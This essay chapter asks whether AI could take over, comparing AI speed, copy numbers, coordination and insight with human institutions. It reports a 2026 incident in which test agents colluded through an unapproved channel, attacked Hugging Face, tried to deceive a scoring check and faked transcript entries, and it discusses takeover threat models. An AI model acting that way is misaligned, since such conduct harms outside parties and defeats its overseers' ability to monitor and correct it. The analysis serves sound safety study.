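Software should be one of the areas where fast thinking helps most, and it is also where the evidence is best. The Bun project shows how quickly work can go when almost none of it has to wait for a person. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the copies wrote the new code in about two days and fixed the compiler errors in about 12 hours. Most of the remaining time went on making the program run and pass its tests on six combinations of operating system and processor. Hardware also caused delays. One slow search command could freeze the disk for minutes, and the machine crashed several times when it ran out of space.

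Even with these delays, 11 days is about 33 times faster than Sumner's estimate of a year. But Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes the model he used. Willison (2026) provides outside evidence that the new version works. He inspected his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found signs that it was running on that version. Sumner reports that the translation introduced 19 faults, all since fixed.

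However, Bun was an unusually suitable project. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, and the existing tests made over a million separate checks, so the copies could find most of their mistakes without asking anyone. Sumner still spent most of the 11 days watching for problems and changing the instructions. Eight weeks after the code was merged, the general public could still get the new version only as a preview.

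He and colleagues studied a more ordinary setting, a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. By April 2026 the monthly average per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3. Their main estimate of AI's own effect is smaller, at 1.46 times, because it excludes changes that affected the whole company in a given month. They regard even this as an upper bound for the industry, since the company was keen on AI and did not limit its use.

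Reviewers then had to check the extra code. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold. Pull requests marked as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to acceptance than comparable ones. The company responded by having software do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, though that figure would not reflect defects that take months to appear.

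*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers to study later stages of software development. AI tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of related changes) by up to 180 per cent. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50 per cent, and releases by only 30 per cent. In four app stores, more new apps appeared, but their total use in the first three months did not grow.

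The contrast between 180 and 30 per cent is slightly unfair. The larger figure includes agents that work without supervision. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers calculated no effect of these agents on releases because they cannot release software directly. Without these agents, commits rose by about 140 per cent, which is still far more than releases rose.

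Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate a low elasticity of substitution, 0.25, which means that one input cannot easily replace the other. A simplified example is a single stage where code and human effort initially count equally. If human effort stays fixed, even an unlimited supply of code would raise that stage's output by only about 26 per cent (a factor of 2^(1/3)). As with Amdahl's formula, speeding up one part of a process without limit still gives a limited gain.

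These results are compatible with the Bun project. Writing code faster sped up the work greatly where tests could do nearly all the checking, but helped much less where people still had to review the code or decide what was worth releasing. An AI trying to take over would not want a human reviewer, and it would benefit if companies dropped human review because they couldn't keep up. Working without a reviewer might let it work as fast as the Bun project, but it would lose a way of finding mistakes, and nobody has a set of a million tests for a plan to seize power. The AI could rehearse parts of such a plan in simulation, but it would discover many of its mistakes only by acting, when people could notice them too.

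### Games and the real world

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that games give a misleading picture of what AI can do quickly. AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself and surpassed every human player within hours. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay, contrasts this with self-driving cars, which also improved by using what they learned to collect better data, but took more than two decades to develop. Losing a chess game harms no one, but a car that makes a mistake on a public road may kill someone, so its developers have to expand their trials slowly. Drug testing and economic policy have similar limits, because they require experiments on people. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to far outperform humans at few real tasks, because human limitations are rarely as severe as they are in chess.

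They add that even a finished technology spreads slowly. In his slides, Narayanan summarises this as "Adoption happens at human speed". His example is that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures date from August 2024, and use has grown a great deal since. The company described in He et al. is better evidence for Narayanan's view. It pushed its staff to use AI and still needed ten months to double their output.

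The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, disputes both claims. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. Self-driving cars needed two decades because their software learned much less from each hour of experience than a person does, and future systems might learn more. The group also argues that the speed of adoption will depend mostly on the boldest users, particularly AI companies, governments and armies, and little on the most cautious.

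The reply about driving is only partly convincing. A system that learns more from each hour of driving needs fewer hours, but it can't make those hours pass faster. Proving that it drives safely also takes longer than learning to drive, because fatal accidents are so rare that a company may need many millions of miles of driving to show that its cars cause fewer of them than people do. However, the company must prove this to satisfy regulators and customers. An AI seizing power would not have to satisfy them, so Narayanan and Kapoor's examples probably overstate how much the world would slow it down. It would still be delayed by physical processes and by the people whose help it needed.

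The argument about adoption is stronger. If a few armies or AI companies give a system the access it needs for a takeover, slow adoption elsewhere, such as in hospitals and law firms, offers no protection. But those armies and companies could also use AI to watch for an attack.

Whether an AI could finish before institutions react, as Yudkowsky suggests, depends on how much of the plan remains when people notice it and how long they need to stop it. Suppose a government needs 30 days to stop a plan after noticing it. If it notices the 60/40 project from the formula at the beginning on the first day, it has enough time, because the AI needs 40.6 days. If 99 of the original 100 days were spent thinking, the AI would finish in about two days, and the government would be too late. But the government would also be too late to stop the 60/40 project if the AI kept it secret for the first 15 days,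 because only 25.6 days would remain. Human plans can succeed through secrecy too. A coup may succeed because the army learns of it too late, even though everyone involved thinks at the same speed. Speed is therefore most useful in the part of a plan that an AI can't hide.

Institutions can also prepare quick responses in advance. Many stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall too far, and security software can disconnect a computer before anyone looks at the alarm. These measures work at machine speed and, like the Target employee stopping a thief, don't need to wait for head office. But they only cover events that someone foresaw, and a fast opponent could change its methods many times while a committee revised the rules.

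## Numbers of copies

Once a company has trained a model, it can start another copy by loading the same file onto more chips. The new copy has every skill of the first, and the only added expense is the computing power to run it. Sumner could therefore translate Bun with 64 copies of Claude without finding 64 programmers who knew both languages or waiting for them to leave their jobs.

People are much harder to duplicate. A surgeon needs well over ten years of education, and the second surgeon takes as long to train as the first. Institutions reduce this problem by writing procedures, but a manual contains only what someone managed to write down, and each new employee still has to learn it.

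Copying an AI model adds workers without adding skills. If a model can't run a chemical plant, a million copies of it probably can't either. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, uses one variable for the number of "digital workers" available for the tasks that AI can do and another for the share of all tasks that AI can do.

### Karnofsky's calculation

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used copying to argue that AI systems could defeat humanity even if they were no more intelligent than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he supposes that around 2036 a company trains a system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. When training ends, the company can use the same computing power to run a great many copies:

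copies that can run for a year = training compute / compute one copy uses in a year

Compute here means the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Karnofsky takes his inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much compute human-level AI might need, partly by comparison with the human brain. He assumes 10^30 FLOP for training and 10^14 FLOP per second for running one copy. Dividing the first by the second gives 10^16 seconds of work. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the same compute could run about 317 million copies for a year, which he rounds to 300 million.

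Both inputs differ from Cotra's central estimates. The compute needed to run each copy is about a tenth of her figure, and the training compute is about ten times what she expected to be available in 2036. Karnofsky chose these inputs to fit an early arrival of human-level AI, and notes that her central assumptions would give more copies at a later date.

He says this number is over 1,000 times the number of employees at Intel or Google, over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, which he puts at about 5 billion. He expects it to keep growing, possibly into the billions, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the same chips.

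The comparison with the workforce understates the copies' output in one respect, because a copy can run for all 8,760 hours of a year, whereas a full-time employee works about 2,000. If a copy got as much done in an hour as a person, 317 million copies would do the work of about 1.4 billion people. But Karnofsky's conclusion concerns an AI population about as large as humanity or larger, and 300 million copies are too few for that. His conclusion therefore depends on the round-the-clock work, the later growth, or both.

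### The same calculation with current figures

AI companies rarely publish how much compute they use for training, so the first input has to be assumed. A reasonable figure for a large training run in 2025 is 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, provides a rough check. Its *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that in autumn 2025 OpenAI had hardware equivalent to about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. About 480,000 of these ran models for users and performed around 10^25 FLOP a day. At the same rate per chip, the other 620,000 could have completed the assumed training run in just under 40 days.

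Epoch AI estimates that running GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, which scales to 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. The calculation below uses 250 billion FLOP per token and 2.5 million tokens a day, which are about the geometric means of these ranges.

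1. One day's work takes 2.5 × 10^11 × 2.5 × 10^6 = 6.25 × 10^17 FLOP.
2. A year of 250 working days takes about 1.56 × 10^20 FLOP.
3. The training compute would therefore pay for 5 × 10^26 / (1.56 × 10^20), or about 3.2 million working years.

On the same basis, Karnofsky's inputs give 1.4 billion copies, over 400 times as many. A day's work takes about a fifth of the compute he assumed, but the training run is 2,000 times smaller than his.

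The new result assumes that both inputs describe the same model and that other office work takes about as many tokens as these software tasks. It also assumes that chips do as much useful computation when running a model as when training it. That is probably too generous, because Epoch AI thinks running models uses only 5 to 30 per cent of a chip's capacity. Since the calculation only multiplies and divides, a tenfold error in any input causes a tenfold error in the result.

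| Inputs | Working years |
|---|---|
| As above | 3.2 million |
| Training compute ten times larger | 32 million |
| Training compute ten times smaller | 320,000 |
| Ten times as much compute per token | 320,000 |
| Ten times as many tokens per working day | 320,000 |
| A tenth as many tokens per working day | 32 million |
| Karnofsky's inputs | 1.4 billion |

The number of tokens is perhaps the weakest input. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post about AI's future electricity needs, describes the number of tokens per unit of useful work as poorly measured. Epoch AI also made an estimate from the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute. This gives only 240,000 tokens for a working day, which is close to the table's row with a tenth as many tokens.

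Epoch AI applied both methods to the hardware that OpenAI was actually using to run models, which produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. One method gives 80 million digital workers and the other 2.4 to 24 million. Its combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. An older method, which divides OpenAI's compute by an estimate of what a human brain does, gives only about 100,000. (Epoch AI calls this 500 times fewer than its own estimate, but the two figures differ by a factor of about 70.)

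That interval is too wide to be very informative, and its upper end is as high as Karnofsky's figure. All these numbers of workers also apply only to tasks that the model can already do. As Epoch AI points out, OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports figures that Anthropic released in September 2026 on its use of agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks over many steps. In August of that year, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. This is one ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's 300 million, but about three times the number of people at all the leading AI companies combined, which Epoch AI had put at around 10,000 a year earlier.

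Thirty thousand agents do not produce as much research as 30,000 extra researchers would. Anthropic said that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the research it measured. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later investigated the company for 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. The two figures differ partly because the first covers a whole year and the second only the newest model. The second also comes from informal polls and interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses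 that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

### What institutions lack

Institutions can already draw on large numbers of people. The world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff, and the US armed forces have about as many members, including reserves. A few organisations of this size together match Epoch AI's figure of 7 million. No employer has 300 million workers, but China and India each have more than 900 million people of working age. So a takeover argument that relies only on a large number of AI workers fails the first of the three questions, at least at present numbers.

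Institutions cannot grow as fast as an AI can be copied. The American armed forces expanded from fewer than half a million people in 1940 to about 12 million in 1945. This was extraordinarily fast for an institution, but it took five years, and most of the recruits had to leave other work. A company that finishes training a model can switch its computers to running copies within days, without taking anyone from another job.

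However, that jump can happen only once for each set of computers. After that, running more copies requires more chips or ways to run each copy on fewer chips. OpenAI's spending on compute rose from $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025, so its AI workforce might double in a year even without better software. An army can also double in a year during wartime, but it eventually runs out of people to recruit.

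Institutions also can't make all their members equally skilled. A government with one outstanding cryptographer can't have her work on ten thousand problems at once, whereas ten thousand copies of a model can each take one with equal skill. But the copies also share weaknesses. If one copy misreads a contract, the others are likely to misread it the same way, so asking more copies is less useful than asking several different lawyers.

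The remaining difference is cost. Epoch AI estimates that a task that takes a software engineer an hour costs $50 to $100 in the engineer's time, while GPT-5 can do it for $1 to $10, if it can do it at all. At that price, an organisation can afford to assign AI workers to jobs it would otherwise leave undone, such as reading every document in an archive.

Governments and the companies that own the computers can also run copies for their own purposes, so none of this is unique to an AI acting for itself.

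### Work that does not divide

Kasparov's game against the World shows the benefits and limits of putting many people on a task that is hard to divide. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Before each vote, they heard from four young advisers, including Irina Krush, then 15 and the US women's champion. They also compared analysis on an online forum. The game lasted four months and 62 moves.

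Yudkowsky is right that the crowd did not play better than Kasparov, the best player in the world. But it played much better than most of its members could have alone, because different people examined different continuations and shared what they found. Nobody in the crowd was as strong as Kasparov, so the game shows what happens when an organisation adds weaker players. Fifty thousand copies of Kasparov would all have been as strong as he was, but they would probably have played only somewhat better than one Kasparov with the same time for each move, since they would have known the same things and tended to overlook the same replies.

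Amdahl's formula applies here in its original form, where *p* is the share of the work that can be divided and *k* is the number of copies. If 90 per cent of the work can be divided, a thousand copies finish about 9.9 times as fast as one, and 300 million are still less than 10 times as fast. Almost all of Karnofsky's copies would therefore be unnecessary for a single project of this kind.

Copies would be more useful if they had many separate projects, or one that could be divided almost completely. For example, when searching software for security flaws, each copy can examine a different program. An AI that wanted power could also use copies to hold separate conversations with thousands of officials, or to monitor a whole population's messages, which police states have needed enormous staffs to do. But deciding when to act and whom to trust is a single problem, and an AI no better at it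 than a human strategist would gain little from copies.

### Finding enough for the copies to do

A manager who suddenly received a million new employees would struggle to use them. Someone would have to assign their work, prevent duplication, and check the results. Extra designers, like faster ones, would also have to wait for factories and trials. And a company might have only a year or two to turn ideas into goods or weapons before rivals had similar systems.

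Anthropic already has a mild form of this problem. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Human attention is the limit, so employees have built tools to monitor the agents. Anthropic has suggested that 100-person companies could one day do the work of 100,000-person organisations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If agents did the extra work, each person would be responsible for as much output as about a thousand human workers produce, far more than anyone could read.

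One reply is that copies can manage other copies. An AI seeking power would not need a person to read the copies' work, although it would still have to catch their mistakes. Companies may also learn to organise large numbers of agents before human-level systems arrive, so the million new workers would not take them by surprise. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress at Anthropic, which suggests that the shortage of attention is not yet a hard limit.

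Demand does not seem to be the limit at present either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a May 2026 analysis by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, who found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. But this shortage also makes a sudden increase in copies harder, because an AI would have to divert chips that paying customers wanted. A takeover would also create its own demand for workers, whatever the market wanted, and desk work would be only part of what it required. Cortés needed tens of thousands of allies who could fight, and disembodied copies could not have replaced them.

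Karnofsky's conclusion depends on there being a very large number of copies, though some readers who doubt the figure of several hundred million think it would hold with fewer. He assumes that the AI systems are about as capable as people, so their advantage comes from their numbers and the resources those numbers bring. With 3 million copies instead of 300 million, they would be about as numerous as the staff of one or two very large employers, and their advantage would have to come from something else, such as better cooperation or insight.

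### The amount of AI labour

Grace treats the total amount of new cognitive labour as an empirical question that the usual takeover argument leaves out. If all AI systems together were slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann, they probably couldn't take over the world, but they probably could if they were as capable as a million modern civilisations. The amount that matters is smaller than the total, because much AI labour may have no goal of its own, and most of the rest may go to the tasks that people assigned. If 1 per cent of Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers somehow worked towards a takeover, there would be 70,000 of them, fewer than the combined staff of many intelligence services and armies.

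She uses the Manhattan Project to show how much labour a major new weapon takes. The project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help. If "several" means three, that is about 300,000 working years. The updated calculation gives 3.2 million, about ten times as many, so copying weakens her point that a society-sized achievement needs a society-sized workforce. But most of the project's workers built and ran factories, which a model cannot do from a data centre. The work also had to be done in the right order, so ten times the labour would not have produced a bomb in a tenth of the time.

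Karnofsky's calculation is one answer to Grace's question, for the moment when the first human-level system appears. Grace thinks AI may instead do only a minuscule fraction of the world's thinking for an extended period, which would give people experience in dealing with its attempts to gain power. Epoch AI's central estimate of 7 million fits her description better so far. It is about 0.14 per cent of Karnofsky's 5 billion people of working age, and existing models can do only some of those people's tasks. At one doubling a year, the number would reach 5 billion in nine to ten years. The period would be much shorter if models also became cheaper to run each year, and longer if the supply of chips or electricity fell behind.

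## Acting with one purpose

Members of a large organisation work partly for the organisation and partly for themselves. Economists use the term principal-agent problem for the loss that arises when the people doing the work have different aims or information from the people directing it. For example, a company's owner wants profit, but a salesman wants his bonus and may promise customers a delivery date that the factory can't meet. The owner can't easily prevent this, because nobody else at the company knows what the salesman promised.

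The loss tends to grow with size. Wu, following Bostrom, explains that members who put their own interests first are harder to spot in a large group than in a small one, and that colleagues who profit from this behaviour may help hide it. Sharing the proceeds is a weak remedy. If a thousand people divide their earnings equally, someone whose extra effort brings in $1,000 receives $1 of it. The economist Bengt Holmström proved in 1982 that, under standard assumptions, no way of dividing a team's whole output gives every member enough reason to do their best when nobody can observe individual effort.

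Managers can supervise the staff, but part of what they intend is lost at each level below them. Oliver Williamson, another economist, modelled this in 1967 by assuming that each layer carries out only a fraction of what the layer above intends. If that fraction is 90 per cent, about 53 per cent of the original intention remains after six layers (0.9^6). Each layer also delays information going up. Without layers, everyone has to talk to everyone else, which means 499,500 pairs in a group of a thousand people.

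Large organisations also leak information, since any disloyal employee can talk to a competitor or a newspaper. Few of their members are devoted to them. Arbital points out that directors and employees won't go to any lengths to keep their company alive, and that some executives respond lazily to competition.

### Refusal as a safeguard

Some of these losses protect the public. Nobody can seize a state alone, because someone has to arrest the ministers, guard the prisoners and pay the troops, and afterwards the civil service has to keep working for the new rulers. Any of these people may refuse. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp's troops took Berlin and the German government fled, but civil servants would not carry out Kapp's orders and a general strike shut down the city. Kapp gave up after four days. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but officers of an elite KGB unit refused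 to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

Suppose a plot needs 50 people, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing in a way that ruins it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent. But real soldiers and officials watch each other, so obedience can spread as easily as refusal. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne found that about half of the coups attempted between 1950 and 2010 succeeded. Refusal is therefore an unreliable safeguard against a coup in one country. It should work better against an attempt to control the whole world, which would need the obedience of far more people, many of them loyal to other governments.

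### The case for copies

Arbital's list of differences includes an AI's ability to run copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. The argument is that copies of one model have the same goals, so none of them gains by cheating the others. They can exchange information much faster than people can, and one copy can give another its complete notes. There would also be no disloyal staff. Wu makes the stronger claim that betrayal will never happen, because whatever harms the whole system also harms the interests of its parts.

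If this is right, 50 copies in the same situation would probably all make the same decision. If there is a 5 per cent chance that they refuse, the chance that none refuses is 95 per cent, compared with 8 per cent if each decided independently. But acting alike could also protect people. If the developer had trained the model to refuse such requests reliably, all 50 copies would refuse, and the plotters could not find a more willing one.

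The weakest premise is that identical weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, guarantee identical aims. If a model wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible, every copy prefers the same outcome and has no reason to mind which copy brings it about. But if it wants to finish its own task or please its own user, each copy wants something different, and their aims can conflict, as when one copy bargains for a buyer and another for the seller.

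Copies also diverge as they work. A model's behaviour depends on its instructions and on what it has read since it started, so a copy that has spent a week on a project has information and goals that a new copy lacks. Wu's claim about betrayal depends on the parts sharing the interests of the whole. That is plausible for a single system built as a unit, but Wu would need to show it for thousands of copies with separate jobs.

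Unity is also useful only to a group that is already capable. A sect with a hundred wholly devoted members has solved the principal-agent problem, but it is still limited to what a hundred people can do.

### Experiments on teams of agents

Even agents with no conflict of interest may coordinate badly. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In one kind, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the others, the agents answered to a coordinator, debated with each other, or did both. The study tested 260 combinations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. Teams and single agents had the same total computing budget, so a team could not do better merely by doing more work.

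The table shows how the success rates of teams differed from that of a single agent on five of the six sets.

| Task | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +5.6% | −11% |
| Fixing faults in software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

On the sixth set, which was command-line work, separate agents did 2 per cent better than one agent and teams with a coordinator did 19 per cent worse.

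Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because one can read regulatory filings while another reads the news. The planning tasks are harder to divide because each step depends on the one before. To craft an object, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and finished in three turns. A team gave the recipe and the inventory to different agents, although the work didn't need splitting, and used up its budget on messages. Teams also tended to do worse than single agents on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. If that holds for later models, better agents will gain less from teamwork. But Kim and colleagues' statistical model explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance, so the threshold is rough.

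The equal budget makes this a fair test of teamwork but a harsh test of the takeover argument, since an AI with plenty of computing power could waste some of it on messages and still have enough. Other researchers have nevertheless found similar problems. Cemri and colleagues (2025), whose work *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises, tested seven popular systems for running agent teams on more than 200 tasks and often found minimal gains over one agent. They identified 14 ways the teams failed, including unclear roles, conflicting assumptions and agents that ended the job too early. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) describes an experiment with pairs of agents, each of which saw only part of the information about a problem. Either agent could have solved the problem alone if given all the information, but the pairs did worse than a single agent could. They had trouble working out what each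 agent knew, asking for the missing information and combining it.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) is the hardest result to reconcile with the claim of perfect cooperation. The researchers told groups of agents to maximise the group's revenue, and agents lost nothing by helping each other. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 per cent of the revenue that full cooperation would have produced, while o3-mini, a weaker model, reached 50 per cent. Some of the shortfall was due to incompetence. To separate this from failure to cooperate, the researchers automated one side of the agents' communication, and found that several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. So giving agents the same instruction isn't enough to make them pursue the same goal, even when they lose nothing by helping.

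Better organisation can recover some of these losses. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), a paper by a team at Meta, attributes the losses to the usual designs, in which agents have to read more as the group grows and useful findings get lost among poor ones. The team's own system, which coordinates agents through a shared workspace, beat the alternatives on four kinds of task while using less computing power. It kept improving with up to 128 agents and kept working when some dropped out. A group of 128 is still only the size of a small department in a human organisation, but agent teams have existed for only a few years, while human organisations took centuries to develop their methods.

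### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a much larger group of agents organised itself without being asked. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. Each had to break into a program through a specified weakness and bring back a code as proof, with no contact with the others. Many of the tasks were impossible, which the developers had not intended. Some agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for each other.

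*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents then exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly because they hoped to learn how the test's scoring worked. About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

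The agents organised themselves quickly, and more than 50 were using the message board within a few hours. One agent became the coordinator and, while active, sent roughly a tenth of the board's assignments. Others set up personal mailboxes and rules about who could change shared files. The investigators report that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. Some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues did not notice many agents leaving the work to others, although Holmström's result would predict this.

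Refusals did not stop the attack either. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in. Many recognised that it was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but the investigators describe only one that declined altogether. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did. One informer might have been enough to stop a conspiracy of 700 people.

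The 90 per cent figure probably overstates how willing an average copy would be. It covers only agents already using an unauthorised channel, a small fraction of those OpenAI had started. There was also some dissent over smaller matters. When one agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another objected that this would be social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the first dropped the idea.

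The agents did not behave like a single mind either. The group had a mild principal-agent problem and was inventing institutions to deal with it. One agent promised to sacrifice its chances for an experiment, reasoning "We should obey collective", then tried to postpone the experiment for two hours until another agent pressed it to keep its word. The agent that had invented one kind of risky experiment cancelled its own attempt minutes before finishing, because the experiment might have spoiled its result. Agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to wait. One announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections. Another accidentally impersonated a colleague, after which some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically.

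The group also spent days on a mistake. Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the correct codes without solving the tasks. But a paper about the test led them to conclude that the scoring system would check how they had obtained each code and reject any they had not earned. Hundreds of agents then looked for a way to deceive this check. OpenAI had not set one up, so they could have had perfect scores by submitting the codes. Copies may be especially prone to such shared errors, although a human team with the same paper could have made this one too. On other questions, however, the agents corrected each other. When one predicted the time of the next wave of computer restarts from very little evidence, others soon showed that the prediction was wrong.

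The agents had not achieved their goal by the end of the period that Wijk and colleagues studied. It is hard to say how far they would have got, because many of them, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment on 12 July. The investigators suspect that some outside process shut them down. The investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and one of them half-seriously called the work a "slop-vestigation", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). They warn that the model may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

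It is also unclear why the agents cooperated. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had sometimes included collaboration with other agents, which might explain why they readily took orders from strangers. The two models also worked together, so cooperation didn't require identical weights. And the agents had a practical reason to cooperate, since many had impossible tasks and a general way to cheat would have helped them all. The incident therefore doesn't show that copies would stay united if their interests diverged, for instance over which should control a captured resource.

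Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky used, wrote afterwards that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That seems too high as a measure of the agents' power. They were trying to pass a test, they ran on OpenAI's computers, and most of their activity ended when their processes did. The remark is easier to defend as a judgement about safeguards. According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI concluded that without proper safeguards, agents can collaborate through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. Someone arguing that AI could take over can cite the incident as good evidence that copies may not inform on each other, but it is much weaker evidence that they would work together efficiently.

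Developers can record an agent's messages and much of its written reasoning, a means of control that employers of people lack. These records allowed Wijk and colleagues to reconstruct the plot. But records can help prevent a plot only if someone reads them in time, and these agents were learning to falsify theirs. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked entries, though all the ones the investigators found were small tests.

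### Leaders with obedient AI

A human leader could use AI to get the same unity. Someone who plans a coup, or an elected president who wants to stay in office illegally, depends on staff who may resign, leak or refuse. If AI systems can draft the decrees, watch the opposition and run the ministries, the leader needs fewer willing officials and can dismiss reluctant ones. In the earlier example, if the number of people whose refusal could ruin the plot falls from 50 to five, the chance that nobody refuses rises from about 8 per cent to about 77 per cent.

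*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, argues that the danger could begin inside AI companies. These companies use their most advanced systems for their own purposes first, and outsiders know little about that use. The report suggests that a company could accumulate power in this way without anyone noticing, and that this could disrupt democratic institutions gradually or abruptly. Its recommendations include rules about who may use such systems, a board to oversee their use, and disclosure to the relevant government agencies.

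For now, a coup still needs people. AI systems can take over much of the paperwork, but soldiers and police officers make the arrests, and Kapp failed even though he controlled the capital's streets. A leader would also need a model that obeyed illegal orders, and AI companies generally train their models to refuse some harmful requests. The engineers needed to remove that training could refuse too. However, the leader would have to win over only a few engineers, compared with many officers in an army, because every new copy of the model would obey once they had changed it. A government that wants to rely on models' refusals therefore has to protect their training as carefully as it now protects the chain of command.

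The AI might also disobey. In OpenAI's test, the agents were instructed to use only the specified weakness, but hundreds of them attacked another company instead. For OpenAI, this was a principal-agent problem on a very large scale. A dictator who staffed his ministries with such agents would be rid of officials with consciences, but he would not know his new workforce's aims.

Unity of purpose therefore distinguishes AI from institutions only if their leaders can't control the AI systems they use. If leaders can control them, states and companies can gain the same unity by buying AI systems. An argument for AI takeover then needs a different basis, although a takeover by people becomes more likely. Each such institution would also face rivals with equally obedient AI staff. If leaders can't control their AI systems but the copies stay loyal to one another, only the AI has this advantage.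 It would be most dangerous in an institution that had already dismissed the people who might have refused to take part.

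## Insight that no group of people could match

Even perfectly loyal copies of an AI can't solve a problem that is beyond every one of them. Groups of people have the same difficulty, and Yudkowsky sees it as a serious limit on institutions. On Arbital, he suggests that some problems need "one BIG brain" that holds every part of the problem at once. The components of such a brain would exchange information much faster than colleagues can by talking, and more computing power could make it bigger.

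### Why average thinkers do not add up

Suppose the company in Yudkowsky's example had given each region of the Go board to a different employee in 2010. Each could have found a good local move, but someone would still have had to choose which region to play in, and that choice depends on how a stone in one corner affects a fight in another. That person would have had to understand the whole board, so the company would have played about as well as that person.

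A bigger company can at least find a better player. If skill follows a normal distribution, the best of 100 people will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 10,000 about 3.9, and the best of all eight billion people about 6.4. Real skills probably don't follow the curve that far out, but recruitment clearly has diminishing returns. No amount of it would help with a problem that required someone 8 standard deviations above the mean.

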